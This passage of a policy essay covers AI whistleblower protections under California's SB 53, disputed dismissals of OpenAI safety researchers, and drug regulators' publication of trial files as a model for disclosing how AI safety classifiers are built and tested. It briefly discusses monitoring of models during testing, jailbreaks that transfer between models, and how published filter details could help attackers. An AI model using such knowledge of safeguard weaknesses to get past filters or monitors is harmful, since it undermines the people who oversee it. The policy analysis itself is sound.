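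Section 1107 would now forbid such an agreement if it prevented a covered employee from going to the Attorney General. The section wouldn't stop a company from paying people not to talk to journalists. Winshell also notes that SB 53 doesn't mention companies taking back equity, though a court might well treat that as retaliation if it followed a protected report.

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies it graded to have published its full whistleblowing policy. SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights every year or to display a notice at work, but it doesn't require them to publish a policy. As a result, outsiders often can't compare what companies promise their staff.

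### Warnings and dismissals in 2026

The clearest example of what an insider can add is a warning that two OpenAI employees gave executives months before the Hugging Face hack. They said the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports this account from a letter by 20 House Democrats, who cite *The New York Times*.

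OpenAI had already answered questions from Congress on 31 August without mentioning the warnings. According to the letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, its reply cited a conference presentation, a blog post, technical reports, and assessments by METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group. Someone could have read all that material and learned a great deal about the hack without learning that employees had identified the weak safeguard in advance.

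OpenAI's admission that it missed earlier signs makes their account more credible, and so does a test it announced in October. In that test, its new monitors replayed the events and flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that better monitoring was possible, though it doesn't show that the monitors would catch an attack nobody has seen before.

It is doubtful whether section 1107 would have protected the two employees. They told executives, whom the law lists as recipients of such reports. But poor monitoring of a test might not have looked like a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53, since even the hack didn't count as a reportable incident.

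On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust". OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that disappearing messages were turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to outsiders.

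*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an article by advocates for AI whistleblowers, adds that Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face hack. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The public can't tell which account is right. If the researchers did share something with an outside group, neither section 1107 nor the federal bill would protect that disclosure, because neither lists private organisations as recipients. Staff who deal with outside evaluators have to rely on the company's own rules about what they may say.

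The researchers also say their dismissal will make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, a claim OpenAI disputes in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information and to explain what the three had shared and with whom.

Two other cases concern safeguards for children, which SB 53 doesn't cover. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January after she objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and warned that the company's safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026) by the campaign group Demand Progress. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with her warnings and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Demand Progress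 also cites a Reuters report that Meta employees had warned that Mark Zuckerberg rejected parental controls for the company's chatbots.

### How much of this reaches the public

Nearly everything the public knows about these cases came from journalists, members of Congress or the employees themselves. If the engineer reports to California's Attorney General, the public-records exemption keeps the report secret. The Attorney General could use it to investigate or to sue over a false statement, and readers might then learn about the classifier from the legal complaint. LawAI doubts that the Attorney General has a clear mandate to act on a report of danger if the company hasn't broken a law.

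An insider's report can also be wrong. An engineer who sees only her own team's logs may not know that another team was screening the same customers in a different way. A fired employee may have reasons to present the facts selectively, and the company has such reasons too. Officials can ask for the logs and settle the matter. Newspaper readers usually can't, so a public accusation gives them better reason to ask the company a precise question than to conclude that a safeguard was off.

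A lack of accusations is even harder to interpret. It could mean that a company applies every safeguard it describes, that employees who know otherwise are afraid to say so, or that they have already reported the problem confidentially.

From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must produce a yearly report on the employee reports the office has reviewed. The July 2025 amendments would have required the Attorney General to publish it, according to the California State Assembly, but the final law requires only that it go to the Legislature and the governor. The figures must be anonymised and aggregated, and must not compromise trade secrets or an employee's confidentiality. Even a simple count could show how often insiders think the published documents are false, if it separated reports of broken framework promises from reports of danger. The law doesn't require that breakdown, and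 the Attorney General may consider it too revealing.

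## How drug regulators opened their files

Drug companies, like AI developers, give regulators far more evidence than they publish. Outsiders saw very little of it until about 2010, but regulators in Europe and Canada have since released thousands of companies' clinical trial reports. Researchers who read such reports found that some widely used drugs were less effective or more harmful than they had appeared in medical journals. The regulators mostly released trial results and kept manufacturing details confidential. This is therefore a stronger precedent for publishing evidence that an AI safeguard works than for publishing how the developer built it.

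### What a drug dossier contains

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the EU usually sends a dossier to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses the drug for all member states. EMA's *Clinical data publication* lists the main clinical parts: a critical analysis of the evidence (the overview), a longer factual summary, and a clinical study report on each trial. Other parts cover manufacturing.

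The clinical study report matters most to researchers. Under an international guideline, ICH E3, it includes the protocol (the plan the company wrote before the trial), the plan for the statistical analysis, results on every outcome, and listings of individual patient data, according to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*. In 2011 EMA released 16 of these reports on the flu drug Tamiflu. They ran to 25,453 pages, or nearly 1,600 each on average, according to *Open data 5 years on*.

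A journal article on the same trial might be only ten pages long, but selective reporting is a bigger problem than length. Companies and their authors can leave a disappointing trial unpublished, or publish it and feature whichever outcome looks best. Readers who have only the article can't tell whether the featured outcome is the one the company originally planned to measure. *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples of such selective reporting across 40 medical conditions and about 50 treatments.

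### Antidepressants in print and in the regulator's files

Researchers need a complete list of trials, including unpublished ones, to measure selective reporting. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one. Companies must register every trial they intend to use to support an application, state in advance how they will analyse it, and submit the results along with the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse.

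Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants as their list. It contained 74 trials with 12,564 patients. They searched for a journal article on each trial and, when they couldn't find one, asked the company whether it had published the results. They then compared what the FDA had concluded with what a reader of the article would conclude:

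| FDA's judgement of the trial | Published, in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable (12) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative (24) | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Companies had left 23 of the 74 trials (31%) unpublished. Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive in the articles. The FDA considered only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive.

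The 11 articles that contradicted the FDA reported trials in which the drug had failed on the outcome named in the protocol. Nine of the articles omitted that result and two played it down. Turner and colleagues couldn't determine how far companies, authors or journal editors were to blame for the overall pattern.

The drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues counted every trial, but by a smaller margin. The average benefit was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an overstatement of 32%. For individual drugs, the overstatement ranged from 11% to 69%.

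Turner and colleagues worked from the FDA's own reviews, without the companies' full study reports. For eight of the drugs, they used paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the US Freedom of Information Act. A regulator's assessment can therefore be enough to expose selective publication if it covers every trial. But *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, another analysis of antidepressants, found that the files the FDA supplied lacked the average improvement for nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit.

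Publication has since improved. In an update with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported 47% of the trials that weren't positive, up from 11% for the older drugs, and had exaggerated the average benefit by half as much. The sample is small, and the files were probably not the main reason for the change. Between the approvals of the two groups of drugs, new rules began requiring companies to register trials publicly and report their results.

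### Tamiflu

Governments stockpiled Tamiflu (oseltamivir) for use in a flu pandemic. In 2006 Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, accepted that the drug reduced complications. It relied partly on an article that pooled ten of the manufacturer's trials, eight of them unpublished. Cochrane's reviewers later decided to work from clinical study reports instead.

For *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (2014), Jefferson, Jones and colleagues obtained 107 reports from EMA and the manufacturers Roche and GlaxoSmithKline. Their formal analysis covered 20 trials of Tamiflu and 26 of a similar drug, Relenza. Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, but had no significant effect on hospital admissions. It caused nausea in about one extra patient in 28 and vomiting in one in 22.

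The reports showed how weak the evidence on pneumonia was. Tamiflu seemed to prevent one case per 100 adults treated, but patients reported these cases themselves and nobody verified them. The effect wasn't significant in the five trials with a more detailed diagnostic form. No trial had defined pneumonia. Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the trials couldn't settle whether the drug reduced complications.

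Two years later, *ECDC expert opinion on efficacy and effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors* (Penttinen and Catchpole, 2016) still described a "heated public debate", and European guidance generally recommended the drugs for patients sick enough to need hospital care.

### Study 329

The full reports on Tamiflu corrected a mistaken impression that articles had given. The case of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) is more troubling because the company's own study report was also misleading.

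Study 329 was a trial of paroxetine in 275 depressed adolescents. A 2001 journal article presented the drug as safe and effective for them. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, reanalysed the trial according to its original protocol. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The difference wasn't statistically significant and was well below the 4 points the protocol had set as clinically meaningful. The only significant results in the 2001 article came from four outcomes that weren't in the protocol. The drug's manufacturer said it had added them to an analysis plan before anyone knew which patients had taken the drug, but it never produced the plan despite the researchers' repeated requests.

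The count of patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour depended on which document one read:

| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article, 2001 | 5 | 1 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 1 |
| Reanalysis, 2015 | 11 | 2 |

This is partly because the company had mostly classified these events as "emotional lability". Staff had also failed to copy some side effects from the patients' original forms into the study report. Le Noury and colleagues checked the forms of 31 patients on paroxetine and found 159 side effects, of which the report listed 136.

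GSK, not a regulator, supplied these files. It had put the study report on its website, and after negotiation it let the researchers view about 77,000 pages of patients' forms through a remote desktop. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts that New York's attorney general had sued the company in 2004 for suppressing and misreporting trial data.

Correcting the published article took even longer than opening the files. GSK denied that the article was false or misleading. In 2012 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included promoting the drug unlawfully for adolescents, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The journal attached its first warning to the article in September 2025, ten years after the reanalysis and shortly after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. A judge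 later dismissed the lawsuit, Retraction Watch reports.

### Europe's change of policy

The European Medicines Agency used to refuse many requests for trial documents. The European Ombudsman called these refusals "maladministration", and in 2010 the agency adopted a policy of releasing documents on request once it had finished assessing a drug. *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level* reports that the agency released more than 1.9 million pages over the next few years. In 2026 the Ombudsman also called the European Commission's refusal to release X's risk report "maladministration", but the Commission did not change its position.

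The Tamiflu reviewers applied two months after the 2010 policy began and received their 16 reports, unredacted, within four months. *Open data 5 years on*, which describes 12 requests by members of the same group, found that batches became smaller and took longer to arrive as demand grew.

EMA then decided to publish files without waiting for requests. Guido Rasi, its director, told a meeting in 2012 that "we are not here to decide if we publish clinical-trial data, but how". The resulting rules, called Policy 0070, cover dossiers submitted from 2015 onwards, including those for drugs that EMA rejects or companies withdraw. EMA published the first files in October 2016.

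In December 2018 EMA stopped publishing because it was moving from London to Amsterdam after Brexit and needed its staff for other work. The pandemic then prolonged the pause, except for Covid-19 drugs and vaccines. EMA resumed publication with new active substances assessed from September 2023 and expanded it in 2025 to most other new applications, but not to generics or close copies of biological drugs.

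### The court rulings of January 2020

Some companies went to court to stop EMA from releasing their files. PTC Therapeutics sued over a clinical study report on a drug for people, and MSD Animal Health sued over toxicology reports on a veterinary drug. Both lost in the EU's General Court and appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

The companies argued that such reports were confidential as a class. FDAnews' *EU Court of Justice Confirms Access to Data in Marketing Authorization Applications* (2020) reports that the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument. According to the Court's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), a company that objects to release has to explain the "nature, purpose and scope" of the data whose disclosure would harm it. Neither company had shown concrete harm.

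These cases arose under Regulation 1049/2001, which also governs requests for Model Reports, but they are of limited use to researchers because EMA wanted to release the documents. The court upheld its right to do so, treating a presumption of secrecy as optional for EU institutions. EMA had chosen not to apply one, whereas the Commission has used such presumptions to keep files closed. If the AI Office decided to release part of a Model Report, the rulings would protect that decision against a vague objection from the developer, but they wouldn't force an unwilling office to release it.

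### Canada's rules and the American pilot

Canada put its policy into law in March 2019. Under the regulations, clinical information in a drug application stops being confidential once Health Canada, the regulator, has made its final decision. The exceptions are information the company didn't use to support the application and test methods that only the company uses. Health Canada publishes new files itself and releases older ones on request. A staff shortage can delay release, but it doesn't make the information confidential again.

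In January 2018 the US FDA announced a voluntary pilot, mentioned in Pink Sheet's *EMA’s Clinical Data Policy One Year On*, that would publish study reports alongside its approval documents. The FDA hoped to include nine drugs, but only one company, Janssen, took part, with one prostate cancer drug. The FDA ended the pilot in 2020. It still publishes its own reviews of approved drugs, the kind of document that Turner and colleagues used.

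### Redactions, delays and readers

EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) has the best figures on how a regulator handles claims of secrecy. It covers the first year of publication, with 54 dossiers and about 1.3 million pages. Companies asked to black out commercially confidential information in 454 places, and EMA rejected 76% of these requests. Half of the rejected requests (172 of 345) concerned information that was already public. In the published files, 134 pages (0.01%) contained a commercial redaction.

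That figure leaves out redactions to protect patients' privacy, which are far more common. Henry-Eude's *EMA update on Clinical Data Publication (CDP)* reports that companies blacked out personal details in 76% of the dossiers. Companies could protect commercial secrets more easily by leaving them out of study reports in the first place, and nobody can count these omissions. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports a senior Janssen official's advice that leaving such information out was the safest course.

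Preparing the files takes a lot of work. In the first year, 14 of the 54 packages failed EMA's initial check, and 19 of the final versions weren't fit to publish when companies first sent them. EMA aimed to publish within 60 days of the Commission's decision on a drug, but didn't have the staff to meet that target. According to Quigley's *Clinical data publication* (2024), the current schedule allows 120 days from the opinion of EMA's expert committee, including up to 84 for reviewing the redactions.

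The suspension did more damage than these delays. When publication was about to restart, Quigley (2023) said in *Policy 0070 relaunch* that EMA had no plan to collect the files on drugs approved during the suspension. EMA later proposed to publish older files only on request. It has now returned to a steady pace, publishing 5,370 documents from 92 procedures in 2025, according to its *Key figures in 2025*.

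People in the drug industry use the files more than independent researchers do. In the website's first year, more than 3,600 people used it and downloaded documents over 80,000 times for non-commercial research. But EMA reported that 62% of respondents to a user survey came from the drug industry and 14% from universities. Companies also make most of the requests for unpublished documents, which numbered 732 in 2025. A regulator that opens its files should therefore expect many of the readers to be a company's rivals.

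A few researchers can still make good use of clinical study reports. *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070* contacted academics who had published work based on the reports, and all who replied said they could not have done their analyses without them. But *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* notes that researchers have published few reanalyses of trials, and that only a minority of those were written by entirely independent authors.

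### Where AI filings resemble drug files

Several writers have compared AI regulation with the FDA, mainly to ask whether governments should approve models before release. *Certified Safe* (2024) advocates "earnest consideration" of such a system, after preparatory steps. It cites *An FDA for AI?* (2024), in which Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. They point out that an AI model is harder to define as a product than a drug is, that its possible harms are much less certain, and that many parties build and adapt it. These objections apply less to opening regulators' files, since officials can publish a report without deciding whether the model is safe.

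Like the FDA with antidepressants, the AI Office receives evidence that the public doesn't, from companies that claim trade secrecy and choose what to publish. Because Model Reports must include all the relevant evaluation results, the office could repeat Turner and colleagues' comparison for AI. Suppose a developer tests a classifier against ten kinds of attack and describes in its system card only the six it blocked. Readers of the card would think the classifier had blocked every kind tested, while officials would know that four got through. Nobody has published such a comparison for AI, so it isn't known how selective developers are.

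Study 329 shows why the office should be cautious about trusting the reports themselves. The Model Report is the developer's own account, as the study report was GSK's, and it depends on similar choices about labels. A developer that counts a vague but useful answer as a refusal makes its safeguard look better, just as the label "emotional lability" made paroxetine look safer. The researchers found the missing side effects by going through 93 patients' original forms. The few random samples in a Model Report would miss most errors of that kind.

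### Where the comparison fails

Drug regulators have more leverage than the AI Office. A company can't sell a new drug until it submits a complete dossier and the regulator approves the drug, so it has good reason to supply whatever the regulator asks for. An AI developer can release its model without waiting for the AI Office to read the Model Report. Approval also gives drug regulators a natural date for publication. AI models have much shorter commercial lives than drugs, so a delay like EMA's 120 days would matter more. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in September. On EMA's schedule, the file on GPT-5.6 would have come out after Astra.

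The drug industry's common report format took years of international work, and AI has no equivalent. Jefferson and colleagues could combine dozens of trials because the reports followed a similar structure and the trials measured similar things. AI developers choose their own format for Model Reports, so even if the AI Office published all of them, researchers could list the safeguards but would struggle to tell which developer's worked best.

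Drug companies also lose less than AI developers would when a regulator publishes their trials. Patents prevent rivals from selling the same drug, and for years after approval EU regulators won't let the maker of a copy rely on the original company's data. *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* explains that companies still feared rivals would use copied reports to win approval in other countries. An AI developer has much weaker protection. It could patent some training methods, but it would have to publish them, and it could hardly tell whether a rival had used one in private.

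The last difference is that publication can weaken safety, because people who want to get past a classifier can learn from a description of its weaknesses. Some drug data are sensitive too, but publishing trial reports, such as those for Tamiflu, doesn't stop a drug from working. This objection to publication is strongest for the limitations in a Model Report, which are also the part most like the unfavourable results that drug companies used to hide. Some weaknesses may never have a fix, so a regulator that waited for one before publishing might never publish them.

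Unlike drug filings, AI filings contain no patient data, so officials could skip most of the work of removing personal details. But they would have to remove dangerous material, such as a model's answers to questions about pathogens.

### Features that could transfer

EMA's treatment of redactions would be the easiest part to copy. Companies propose redactions and give reasons for them, and officials decide whether to accept them. Under SB 53 and the EU code, developers make the first and usually the only decision about what the public sees. EMA's 76% rejection rate suggests that companies claim far more secrecy than they can justify, though AI developers might have better reasons for some of their claims.

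EMA's choice of what to protect also suits AI. The redactions it accepted included detailed laboratory methods, future development plans and manufacturing details, but it published the evidence that the drug worked. In a Model Report, the closest equivalents to the redacted material are how a developer built a safeguard and what it intends to do over the next six months. An AI Office that followed this example would release the names of safeguards and most test results, and withhold much of level 3.

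Registration before testing could also work for AI. A developer would tell officials which attacks it planned to try on a safeguard and what would count as a failure, and would then have to report the outcome. It wouldn't have to publish anything that helped attackers. Registration would have exposed the changed outcomes in Study 329, which were discovered from the protocol. Developers often change their tests as they learn how a model behaves, so they would need to be allowed to amend the plan, with a date and a reason for each change.

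AI regulators could share work, as drug regulators do. EMA and Health Canada have developed a joint template for reporting how companies anonymise their files, and they divide some of the reviewing. The EU and California could similarly agree on a common format for reporting safeguard tests, so that developers wouldn't have to write up the same tests twice.

Some material will always be too sensitive to publish, and the arrangements for viewing the Study 329 forms show what to avoid. The remote desktop was so slow that in practice only one researcher could go through the forms. The team checked a third of them, and at least 1,000 pages were missing. A secure reading room for AI filings would need complete files, search tools and enough places for outsiders to find an error that the company hadn't pointed out.

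## Should rules require developers to say how a safeguard was built?

AI disclosure rules can require a developer to state that it dealt with a risk, to report how well its safeguard works, or to explain how it built the safeguard. A regulator or independent tester often needs the explanation to judge the results, but the case for publishing it is much weaker. Similarly, the European Medicines Agency publishes evidence that a drug works but keeps most manufacturing details secret.

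### Three clauses for the same filter

Suppose a developer uses a classifier to block requests for help with biological weapons. Each of these invented clauses could apply to it, and each answer would comply:

| Kind of rule | Clause | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | "Describe how you assess and mitigate the risk that the model helps someone make a biological weapon." | "We assessed this risk, applied appropriate safeguards and judged the remaining risk acceptable." |
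| Results | "Report what share of dangerous biology requests your filter blocks, and what share of ordinary ones it blocks by mistake." | "It blocked 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests and 50 of 10,000 ordinary ones." |
| Method | "Describe how you built the filter, including where the examples came from and how you set the cut-off score." | "Virologists wrote 300 dangerous requests, and a language model reworded each one 13 times. We trained the filter on 3,000 rewordings, along with ordinary questions. We kept the other 900 for testing and added 100 test requests from an outside laboratory. We set the cut-off to block at most 1 in 200 ordinary questions." |

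The statement clause closely resembles a real proposal, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, which would have required companies to publish frameworks that "set out how they assess and mitigate" catastrophic risks. Under that wording, a conscientious company could write ten pages, but another could comply without mentioning that it has a filter.

The answers are worth different amounts to different readers:

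| Kind of rule | Regulator | Rival | Attacker | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Learns that the developer considered the risk | Learns nothing useful | Learns nothing useful | Can't tell which method the developer used |
| Results | Learns the claimed success rate, but not how hard the test was | Gets a target to beat | Learns that about 1 request in 100 got through, but not which kind | Learns that the developer uses a filter (level 2), with some evidence that it works |
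| Method | Can interpret the test and knows what to ask next | Gets most of a recipe | Learns that unfamiliar wording may work better | Can try to reproduce the filter (level 3) |

### What the method adds

The best argument for requiring developers to disclose the method is that the results can be misleading without it. In the example, 900 of the 1,000 test requests were rewordings of requests the filter had seen in training. If the filter blocked all 900 of those and 90 of the 100 new ones, the developer could truthfully report a failure rate of 1%, although the filter missed 10% of the new requests. A regulator who had read how the filter was built would know to ask for the two figures separately.

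The same problem affects comparisons between companies. A second developer might test its filter only on new requests and report that it blocked 95% of them. Readers who saw only the results would rank this filter below the first, though it is probably better.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) is the final report of the governor's working group that preceded SB 53. It recommends that companies disclose the mitigations they apply against each risk and the safety case, which is the developer's argument for why its model is safe enough. This amounts to level 2 with reasons, and a company could supply it without disclosing how it built its filter. Even that would be more than companies were publishing. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, developers averaged 47% for transparency about risks and 31% for mitigations.

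The working group also expects disclosure to improve companies' behaviour. If each company's safety measures are public and verified, a company that falls behind will attract scrutiny, which should produce a "race to the top". But a company that wants to catch up can't learn how to build a good filter from a list of its rivals' safeguards. This is an argument for sharing methods, at least among developers.

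But sharing safeguard methods could also help attackers. Bommasani and colleagues note that people can often reuse a jailbreak for one language model on many others. If every developer copied the best published filter, an attacker who got past one copy might get past all of them.

It is hard to tell whether requiring more detail changes what companies do, because the effects of transparency are diffuse and indirect and, as the working group concedes, "often difficult to measure". The antidepressant trials offer some evidence, since journals reported unfavourable ones more accurately after new rules required companies to register trials and report results. Those rules didn't require companies to publish how they made the drugs, so the evidence supports requiring developers to report a safeguard's results more than requiring them to say how they built it.

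### Attackers and rivals

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry response to the second draft of the EU code, objects to "overly detailed" technical documentation. Its reasons include trade secrets and "information hazards", the danger that the information itself helps someone cause harm.

For the biology filter, this danger depends on which part of the method the developer discloses. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that virologists wrote the examples, but the examples themselves would show which wordings the filter recognizes. Bommasani and colleagues similarly think companies can publish general information about risks, but should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, after warning those who can fix them. They add that "security through obscurity" won't work for AI. That is a good reason not to rely on secrecy alone, but publishing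 a filter's cut-off score might still do harm.

Tiered disclosure is a compromise. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers publicly describe "at a high level" the measures that protect model weights from theft, and give a designated agency the details on request. Lawmakers could apply the same arrangement to filters, but it would be better to require developers to give the agency the details automatically, because an official who has read only the phrase "appropriate safeguards" doesn't know what to request.

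A law could also delay publication until the details are less useful to attackers. The delay would have to start when the developer retires the filter, not the model, since one filter can protect several models in turn. Anthropic, for example, used its Constitutional Classifiers on both Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. A company that kept improving the same filter could claim never to have retired it, so the law would also need a maximum delay, with an exception for details that are still dangerous.

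Waiting does less to solve the problem of trade secrets. The industry response gives two examples of such secrets: how a model's architecture departs from standard practice, and information about "each step or stage" of training. The method behind a safety filter can also be valuable, because customers dislike having legitimate questions blocked. If a million people a day asked the example model an ordinary biology question, the filter would wrongly block 5,000 of them. A rival that learned how to halve that number would have a better product.

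The working group replies that companies lose little by publishing what their competitors already know, and that they can give sensitive information to the government at little risk if the government keeps it secure. It also argues that the industry is not yet at the "Pareto frontier", meaning that companies disclose so little now that they could disclose more while giving up almost nothing else they value. This is convincing for the names of safeguards, which several companies already publish without apparent harm, but less so for the details of a method that took a year to develop.

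Tiered disclosure therefore answers the objections about attackers and rivals. But if only officials see the method, they can judge whether a developer's claim is plausible, while other developers can't learn from the method.

### Fast-changing methods and cautious lawyers

Developers also object that the technology changes too fast. Anthropic argued in a July 2025 blog post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025), that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because "evaluation methods become outdated within months". This is a strong argument against a law that requires every developer to use a particular filter, but a much weaker one against a law that requires developers to disclose which filter they currently use, because they can update the disclosure when they change the filter.

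Anthropic makes roughly this distinction in *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, which says that a disclosure law would standardise good practices "without setting them in stone".

Updating the answers takes time. According to the industry response, the draft code's six-monthly reports would divert safety engineers into "redundant documentation". The final code lets a developer skip an update if the model hasn't changed. A method clause could similarly require a new description only when the developer changes how it builds the filter.

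Legal caution is a more serious problem, because SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework binding. A company that described its virologists' 300 requests in its framework might hesitate to replace them with something better, or might lose a month consulting its lawyers first. Lawmakers can largely avoid this by requiring the description in the report on each model instead. A statement like "We trained this filter on 3,000 examples" describes a released model and doesn't commit the company to using the same number next time.

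Regulation can go much further than disclosure without stopping an industry. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of California's building code, which limits the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, and builders still put up houses. But the code reached its present balance through "significant trial and error", and nobody has comparable experience with biology filters. For now, lawmakers have better reason to require developers to disclose how they build these filters than to prescribe a method.

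### Paperwork and results

A method clause could also produce long documents that nobody learns from. Stanford Law School gave SB 53 one of its better scores for transparency because of how much companies must disclose, but found nothing in the law to check whether readers understand the disclosures. Companies can also borrow each other's text, as xAI seems to have done with a passage from OpenAI's framework.

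Asking for "a detailed description" won't prevent this unless someone defines "detailed". The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an OpenAI proposal, notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of the "critical" incidents companies have to report.

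Narrow questions such as "Where did the examples come from?" work better because they are hard to answer with boilerplate and the developer's engineers already know the answers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, companies already produce much of the information that a disclosure law would require, so sharing it is considerably less burdensome than producing it would be. They also recommend a concrete plan for how officials will use the answers, to avoid "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents and nothing else changes.

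The industry response favors "outcome-oriented" rules, which let developers choose their methods. Such a rule might require a filter to block a certain share of dangerous requests. It avoids most objections to a method clause, but it gives developers a reason to choose easy tests. To prevent that, an independent tester could write all 1,000 requests and keep them secret until the test. The tester would still need to know what the developer had trained on, to be sure the requests were new.

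A proposal in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would partly achieve this. It would have Congress require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, covering how well their safeguards work. Developers would have to publish the findings and how they responded. The public would see results that the developer hadn't produced itself, which no current American law provides.

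Other parts of OpenAI's proposal are weaker. CAISI could recommend mitigations but couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. The proposal would also allow redactions to protect "proprietary information", as well as trade secrets and security. That category seems wider than those in SB 53 and could probably cover most descriptions of a company's methods. The proposed federal law would also override state laws on the same risks, presumably including New York's requirement for frameworks "in detail".

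### What developers are willing to disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI both support mandatory disclosure, but mainly of frameworks, tests and results. Responding to the working group's draft, Anthropic called transparency a potentially "low-cost, high-impact" way to gather evidence. It particularly welcomed disclosure of how companies secure their models against theft and test them for national security risks. A developer could disclose both thoroughly without explaining how it trains a model to refuse a request.

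Anthropic has since proposed covering more companies. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, would apply the duties to developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a heavily funded start-up with no revenue, which can avoid SB 53's fullest duties.

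Both companies have commercial reasons to prefer rules that formalise what they already publish. Their objections may still be right, but those motives are a reason to check which objections apply to a confidential filing. The concern that disclosure would help attackers mostly doesn't apply, provided the agency can protect the file.

### A list of judgement calls

Martino Lena proposes a different kind of disclosure. She thinks fixed safety standards may be the wrong target because the technology changes quickly. Instead, she would have the AI Office publish and maintain a list of the points in a model's life at which a developer must make a value judgement. The list could follow the stages of the EU code, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Developers would report what they decided at each point and on what principles, but the Office wouldn't prescribe the decision.

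For the biology filter, the list might include what counts as a dangerous request, how many legitimate researchers the developer is willing to block to stop one attacker, and when it considers the filter tested enough. The developer in the example chose to block at most 1 in 200 ordinary questions, which is a decision about how much inconvenience safety is worth. Another company might accept 1 in 50 and catch more attacks.

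Because every developer would answer the same questions, the Office could see which ones made unusual choices and ask why. Developers could explain most of these choices without giving attackers or rivals enough detail to exploit or copy the safeguard. Martino Lena also points out that the Office could draft a first version from public documents, without waiting for companies to cooperate.

One weakness of the proposal is that developers could answer "we balanced safety and usefulness" at every point, and the Office would have trouble rejecting that answer because it wouldn't set a standard for justifications. Officials also couldn't tell from the listed judgements whether the filter works or whether the test was fair, so they would still need test results.

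Such a rule would also be easier to adopt in Europe than in the United States, where the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure duty if it covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information and isn't unduly burdensome. The source of a filter's training examples is a fact, but a company's reasons for accepting a certain risk of mass death are more open to challenge as "highly subjective". American lawmakers may therefore have firmer legal ground for asking how a company built a safeguard than why it thinks the safeguard is good enough.

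### Critics who want more than disclosure

Some critics think the level of detail matters less than the fact that nobody checks what developers write. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In a paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

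More detail helps a little, because a specific claim is easier to prove false than a vague one. But a company could invent 300 virologists' requests as easily as a success rate, and a reader of the document couldn't tell.

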